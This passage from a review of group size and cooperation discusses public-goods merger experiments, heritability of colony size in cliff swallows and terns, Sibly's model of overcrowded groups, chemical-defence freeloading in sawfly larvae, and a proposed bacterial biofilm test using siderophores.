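To deal with this, their analysis of the merger votes estimates the effects of size and contributions together. People were more willing to merge with a group if it was larger and if its members had contributed more. With the rising return, one additional member in the other group increased willingness to merge about as much as a 1.6-token increase in its average contribution. With the cap, an additional member had the same effect as an increase of only 0.7 tokens.

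Size still mattered with the cap, but this doesn't show that people like large groups for their own sake, because two pairs that merged still gained from the higher return in a group of four. Charness and Yang don't separately estimate votes on mergers that would have created groups of more than four, where additional members no longer raised the return.

Detemple and Kosfeld's votes separate the two more clearly, though in a different kind of choice. Voters knew how many people were willing to commit but not who they were. Once a coalition formed, every member had to contribute everything, so it made no difference how cooperative the other members were. Voters who always rejected coalitions of most but not all of the group approved at least 96% of the coalitions that included everyone. They probably objected to outsiders benefiting without contributing.

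In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players also chose a number before they knew their partners. They voted on the minimum size of a coalition before anyone joined. This minimum, too, determines how many people can stay out and free-ride, so a vote for a large coalition does not necessarily mean that the player wants more partners.

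A direct test of whether people prefer small groups would offer them groups of different sizes whose members had all contributed equally in the past, and would keep earnings per member at a given level of contributions the same at every size. None of these experiments does this. Charness and Yang's capped version comes closest, because fully cooperative groups of four or more earned the same per person at every size. Of the 21 groups of four whose members could still vote, 12 stayed intact, while all six groups with more than five members lost someone. These results don't show a preference for small groups, however, because each member's return on her own contribution was lower in the larger groups, which made free-riding more tempting.

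## Group size and cooperation observed in animals and microbes

In the simulations by Powers and colleagues, individuals inherit a preference for a group size, nearly always get roughly the size they prefer, and cooperate more in small groups. Real animals and microbes may not meet these conditions. The evidence on inherited preferences comes mainly from birds, and some of the best evidence on cooperation in small groups comes from an insect.

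### Inherited preferences in birds

Cliff swallows nest in colonies of a few birds to several thousand. In 1997 and 1998, Charles Brown and Mary Bomberger Brown tested whether young swallows in Nebraska inherit their choice of colony size. They swapped about half of nearly 2,000 nestlings between small and large colonies at around five days old. In 2000, they reported that the birds' first breeding colonies were similar in size to the ones they had hatched in, not the ones they had grown up in.

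Roche, Brown and Brown (2011), in *Heritable Choice of Colony Size in Cliff Swallows*, followed the same birds for the rest of their lives. They estimated heritability, the share of variation in a trait that parents pass on through their genes, by comparing the size of each bird's breeding colony with that of the colony where it hatched. An estimate of 0.41 means that birds hatched in a colony with 100 more nests chose, on average, a breeding colony with 41 more.

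| | Birds that stayed in their own nest | Birds moved to another colony |
|---|---|---|
| First breeding season | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Later seasons | 0.42 | −0.25 |

The negative figure, which can't be a true heritability, means that in later years the moved birds tended to choose colonies unlike the ones they had hatched in. The change was greatest among birds that had hatched in small colonies and grown up in large ones. In their first season they mostly avoided one colony of more than a thousand nests, but later they overwhelmingly chose it. Researchers had fumigated that colony every year to kill blood-sucking bugs, so it was an unusually good place to breed. Roche and colleagues suggest that older birds' knowledge of particular sites may override an innate preference for a certain colony size.

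Even the first-season result may not be entirely genetic. The nestlings had spent several days in their first colony, and Brown and Brown did not rule out effects of very early development, according to Science News' *Birds may inherit their taste for the town*. In some bird species, mothers put different amounts of testosterone into their eggs depending on colony size, and such an effect would look like inheritance.

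Birds with no preference could also produce some of the same pattern. A nestling moved from the largest colony to the smallest must either stay there or breed in a larger one. Danchin, Wajnberg and Wagner (2014), in *Avoiding pitfalls in estimating heritability with the common options approach*, simulated swallows that wandered at random from their foster colony and settled in the first other colony they reached. Between 33% and 91% of the simulations gave results at least as statistically significant as the real ones, depending on how large and small colonies were arranged. At the usual significance level, chance should produce such a pattern in only 2.5% of cases. The problem disappeared when all the simulated nestlings grew up in the same colony and so had the same choices.

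Roche and colleagues' data partly answer this objection. In their first breeding season, birds that had hatched in small colonies but grown up in large ones were much less likely to choose a large colony than birds that had hatched and grown up in large ones. If birds had simply wandered away from the colony they grew up in, the two groups should have ended up in colonies of similar size.

An experiment that gave all birds much the same choices found little sign that group size is inherited. Minias, Drzewińska-Chańko and Włodarczyk (2023), in *Low heritability of social phenotypes in a nonpasserine waterbird*, put small and large rafts on a Polish reservoir where common terns had no natural place to nest. The rafts were a few hundred metres apart and held groups of about 10 to 112 pairs. The heritability of group size was only 0.06 to 0.10, and 57% of young terns first nested on a raft of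 a different size from their parents'. Only 67 young birds returned to breed, but the estimates make a heritability above about 0.2 unlikely. Minias and colleagues suggest that birds may inherit a preference for a colony size but not for how many neighbours they have within a colony. The terns' equal access to every raft might also explain why the results differ from those for the swallows.

All of these studies measured where birds nested but not how much they cooperated, so they can't show whether a preference for small groups is associated with cooperation, as it is in the model by Powers and colleagues.

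### A trait that several individuals produce

An animal's preferred group size also affects the group sizes of others. If an animal leaves one group of four for another, its old companions are in a group of three and its new ones are in a group of five. Fisher argues in *Indirect genetic effects should make group size more evolvable than expected* that this should make group size evolve faster than one would expect from each animal's own genes alone.

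Fisher considers every possible pair of animals and asks whether they are in the same group. Each member of the pair contributes equally to the answer. Let V be the genetic variance that comes from an animal's own sociability. The sociability of its partners contributes another V. The two effects are also perfectly correlated, because genes that lead an animal to join others also give those others more company. The total heritable variance is then

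V + 2V + V = 4V,

where the middle term comes from the correlation. If selection for being in company has strength β, the expected change per generation is β(V + V), twice what it would be without the effect on partners.

In Fisher's example of twelve animals, one sociable animal lives with three others and the remaining eight live in pairs, so the average animal is in a group of 2.7. Replacing just one unsociable animal with a second sociable one, which also attracts three companions, raises the average to 3.3.

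This argument is about speed and doesn't predict whether groups will grow or shrink. If food or predators determine most of the variation in grouping, V may be so small that four times V is still small. Fisher's trait is also a general tendency to be with others, whereas individuals in Powers and colleagues' model prefer a particular group size. Because that model puts individuals with similar preferences together, sociable individuals rarely join those that prefer small groups. In nature they may do so often, and a preference for small groups would then have less effect on the group size an animal experiences.

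Sociability responds to selection in at least one species. Fisher describes experiments by Scott and colleagues, who estimated the heritability of sociability in fruit flies at 0.21 in females and 0.24 in males. They put flies in arenas in groups of 16 and bred from the most sociable members of each group. After 25 generations, sociability had risen by 40% in females and 54% in males. The experiment doesn't test Fisher's prediction about speed, because selecting the most sociable flies within each group doesn't use genetic differences between groups.

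### Why groups may outgrow their best size

In 1983, the biologist Richard Sibly argued that the group size that maximizes its members' fitness is unstable because outsiders gain by joining.

| Group size after an outsider joins | Fitness of each member | Outsider's gain from joining | Total change for existing members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (alone) | 1.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
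| 4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −3.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −3.5 |

Members do best in a group of four, but a solitary animal more than doubles its fitness by becoming the fifth. If nothing stops them, outsiders keep joining until the group has seven members, who are only slightly better off than they would be alone. No member gains by leaving on its own. If three left together, everyone would be better off, but they would have to coordinate.

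Buchanan's swimming clubs avoid such crowding by refusing new members, and some animals can drive outsiders away. Higashi and Yamamura (1993) treated group size as the outcome of a conflict between insiders and outsiders. Fisher explains that this outcome depends on who controls entry and how closely the animals are related. If members can repel outsiders without loss to themselves, the group in the table stays at four. If both sides have to fight and the side with more at stake wins, the fifth animal gets in, because it gains 1.1 and the members lose only 0.4 in total. The sixth would gain 0.8 but the members would lose 1.5, so they keep it out. The group therefore stops at five, between the size its members want and the size that free entry would produce.

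This assumes that members share the work of excluding outsiders. But a single member loses only 0.3 when a sixth animal joins, much less than the outsider gains, and each member would rather leave the fighting to the others. Controlling group size can therefore itself be a public good, and the group may grow too large because some members free-ride.

Sibly's original model ignored kinship, as Gerard and colleagues point out in a review of herd size in large herbivores. Giraldeau and Caraco (1993) and Higashi and Yamamura took relatedness into account. If all the animals in the example are full siblings, each counts a sibling's gains and losses at half their value. Outsiders now stop joining once a group has six members, because a seventh would gain 0.3 but its siblings in the group would lose 3.0 in total. A group of four now accepts a fifth member, because the newcomer gains 1.1, while each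 existing member loses 0.1 and its three siblings in the group lose 0.3 in total. Relatedness thus brings the two sides' preferred sizes closer together, with the members' rising from four to five and the outsiders' falling from seven to six.

Wild groups vary more than either version of this argument suggests. According to *Group breeding in vertebrates* (Safran, 2007), cliff swallows do best in small to medium colonies, yet their colonies range from one pair to several thousand. Free entry could explain the colonies that are too large, but not those that are too small. Lesser kestrels breed more successfully in larger groups, yet some breed alone. Roche and colleagues mention a study in which weaker kestrels chose smaller colonies, where they faced less aggression from dominant birds. This is consistent with residents being able to keep some outsiders away.

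The best group size may also change from year to year. In *Fluctuating survival selection explains variation in avian group size*, Brown, Brown and colleagues (2016) found that larger colonies improved cliff swallows' survival in some years and reduced it in others, with no overall trend. They attribute the changes to food supply and parasites. Several inherited preferences for colony size could then persist together, since none would be best for long.

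In models where preference for group size is inherited, overcrowding matters most when groups are cooperative, because outsiders find them more attractive. A preference for groups of four protects cooperators less if they live in groups of seven.

### Freeloading in sawfly larvae

In *Group Size Dependent Selection for Cooperation Versus Freeloading in Collective Chemical Defence*, Van Meyel, Ritter and colleagues (2026) tested whether cooperation is more valuable in small groups. They studied the caterpillar-like larvae of a pine sawfly, *Neodiprion sertifer*, which live in groups of five to more than a hundred. When a predator threatens them, the larvae raise their heads and tails, and some release a sticky, resinous fluid from their mouths. The fluid helps protect the whole group, but larvae that repeatedly lose it grow more slowly. Others never release any, and earlier work found that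 they grow faster.

The researchers divided wild larvae into 20 groups of five and 20 groups of twenty. In half the groups of each size, they used cotton swabs to remove the larvae's fluid. They placed the groups near the trails of wood ants, which eat the larvae, and counted the survivors after seven hours. Removing the fluid lowered survival, and did so significantly more in groups of five than in groups of twenty (p = 0.0002). Larvae in the larger groups also survived better overall, so group size had a direct benefit like the one Powers and colleagues added to their model.

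The experiment shows that a small group loses more than a large one when its members can't defend it. It doesn't directly show how a freeloader fares among cooperators, because whole groups received the treatment. Measuring that would require putting larvae with and without fluid in the same group and comparing their survival.

In a second experiment, the researchers raised larvae from 16 families in groups of 3, 10 and 20, then simulated an attack on one member of each group. Larvae in groups of 3 were the most likely to release fluid, but the number that did so did not differ significantly between group sizes. If two larvae respond in every group, they make up two thirds of a group of 3 but only a tenth of a group of 20. Van Meyel and colleagues suggest that a certain number of defenders near the victim may be enough. This would resemble a threshold game, in which a larger group allows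 more of its members to free-ride.

Larvae from the same families were in groups of every size, so differences in relatedness can't explain the result. Hunger can't explain it either, because the larvae had unlimited food and grew equally well in all three group sizes. But larvae that released fluid when researchers tested them individually grew as well as those that didn't. The experiment therefore found no harm from cooperating, and only the earlier studies support the idea that larvae that withhold fluid are freeloading.

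Unlike the individuals in Powers and colleagues' model, sawfly larvae adjust their behaviour to group size. An animal that does this would find more cooperative companions by moving to a smaller group, even if cooperation and a preference for small groups were not genetically associated. But it would also have to do a larger share of the work and would lose the safety of a larger group.

### What observation in the field cannot separate

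Small groups in the wild may cooperate more because each member gets back more of what it contributes, because the members are close relatives, or because cooperative individuals prefer small groups. If small groups are single families and large groups form when families merge, relatedness falls as group size rises, and an observer can't tell which of the two affects cooperation. A large group may also have grown because its members cooperated, as in the experiments on self-chosen groups.

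The direct effects of group size further complicate the comparison. *The Evolution of coloniality*, a review of colony size in birds, lists at least 13 drawbacks and 13 benefits of colonial life in cliff swallows. Larger colonies tend to have more trouble with parasites but better protection from predators. Few of these effects require one bird to sacrifice anything for another.

Animals in large groups may also differ from those in small groups to begin with. According to *Variation in neophobia among cliff swallows at different colonies*, groups can differ in their members' age, experience, resistance to parasites and willingness to take risks. If bold birds settle in large colonies and survive well there, they might have survived equally well elsewhere.

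Experiments can separate some of these factors. Swapping nestlings between colonies separates the effects of the colony where a bird hatches from those of the colony where it grows up. Removing the larvae's fluid changes how well a group can defend itself without changing its size. But neither experiment shows whether the benefits of cooperation cause group size to evolve.

### Supplying and withholding iron

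Powers and colleagues propose testing this with bacteria in biofilms, the slimy layers that many bacteria form on surfaces. Bacteria in a biofilm live in small colonies, and new colonies start from single cells or from clumps that break off. The size of these clumps depends partly on the sticky material the bacteria produce, and so partly on their genes. Many bacteria also release siderophores, molecules that collect iron from the surroundings. Making siderophores takes energy, and neighbouring cells can use them too.

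If the bacteria have plenty of iron, they no longer need siderophores, so small clumps lose the advantage of favouring cells that make siderophores. Over many rounds of dispersal, the average clump should become larger, either by chance or because larger clumps have other advantages. The experimenters would then add proteins that bind the iron and make it scarce again. Clumps should shrink as siderophore production becomes associated with traits that lead to smaller clumps.

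Iron could also affect the shape of a biofilm directly, without evolution. Powers and colleagues expect this effect to reverse quickly when the iron supply changes, whereas genetic change would take longer. Growing bacteria from both phases under identical conditions would also test this, since only inherited differences should remain.

The fruit-fly experiment selected directly for sociability. Here the experimenters would change only the need for cooperation and let clump size evolve in response, which makes this a much closer test of the model.

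If groups did not shrink, the result would be harder to interpret. A long period with plenty of iron could leave few siderophore producers, because cells that don't use resources to make siderophores would tend to take over. The prediction also depends on which game siderophore production resembles, because when larger groups had advantages of their own, groups in the model shrank only in the Snowdrift game.

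The origin of the clumps also matters. Founders in the model come from a fully mixed population, while a clump breaks off from a single colony. If that colony consists entirely of siderophore producers, a clump of fifty cells is as cooperative as a clump of five, and small clumps have no advantage. Experimenters could deal with both problems by remixing producers and non-producers before each new round of colonies forms.
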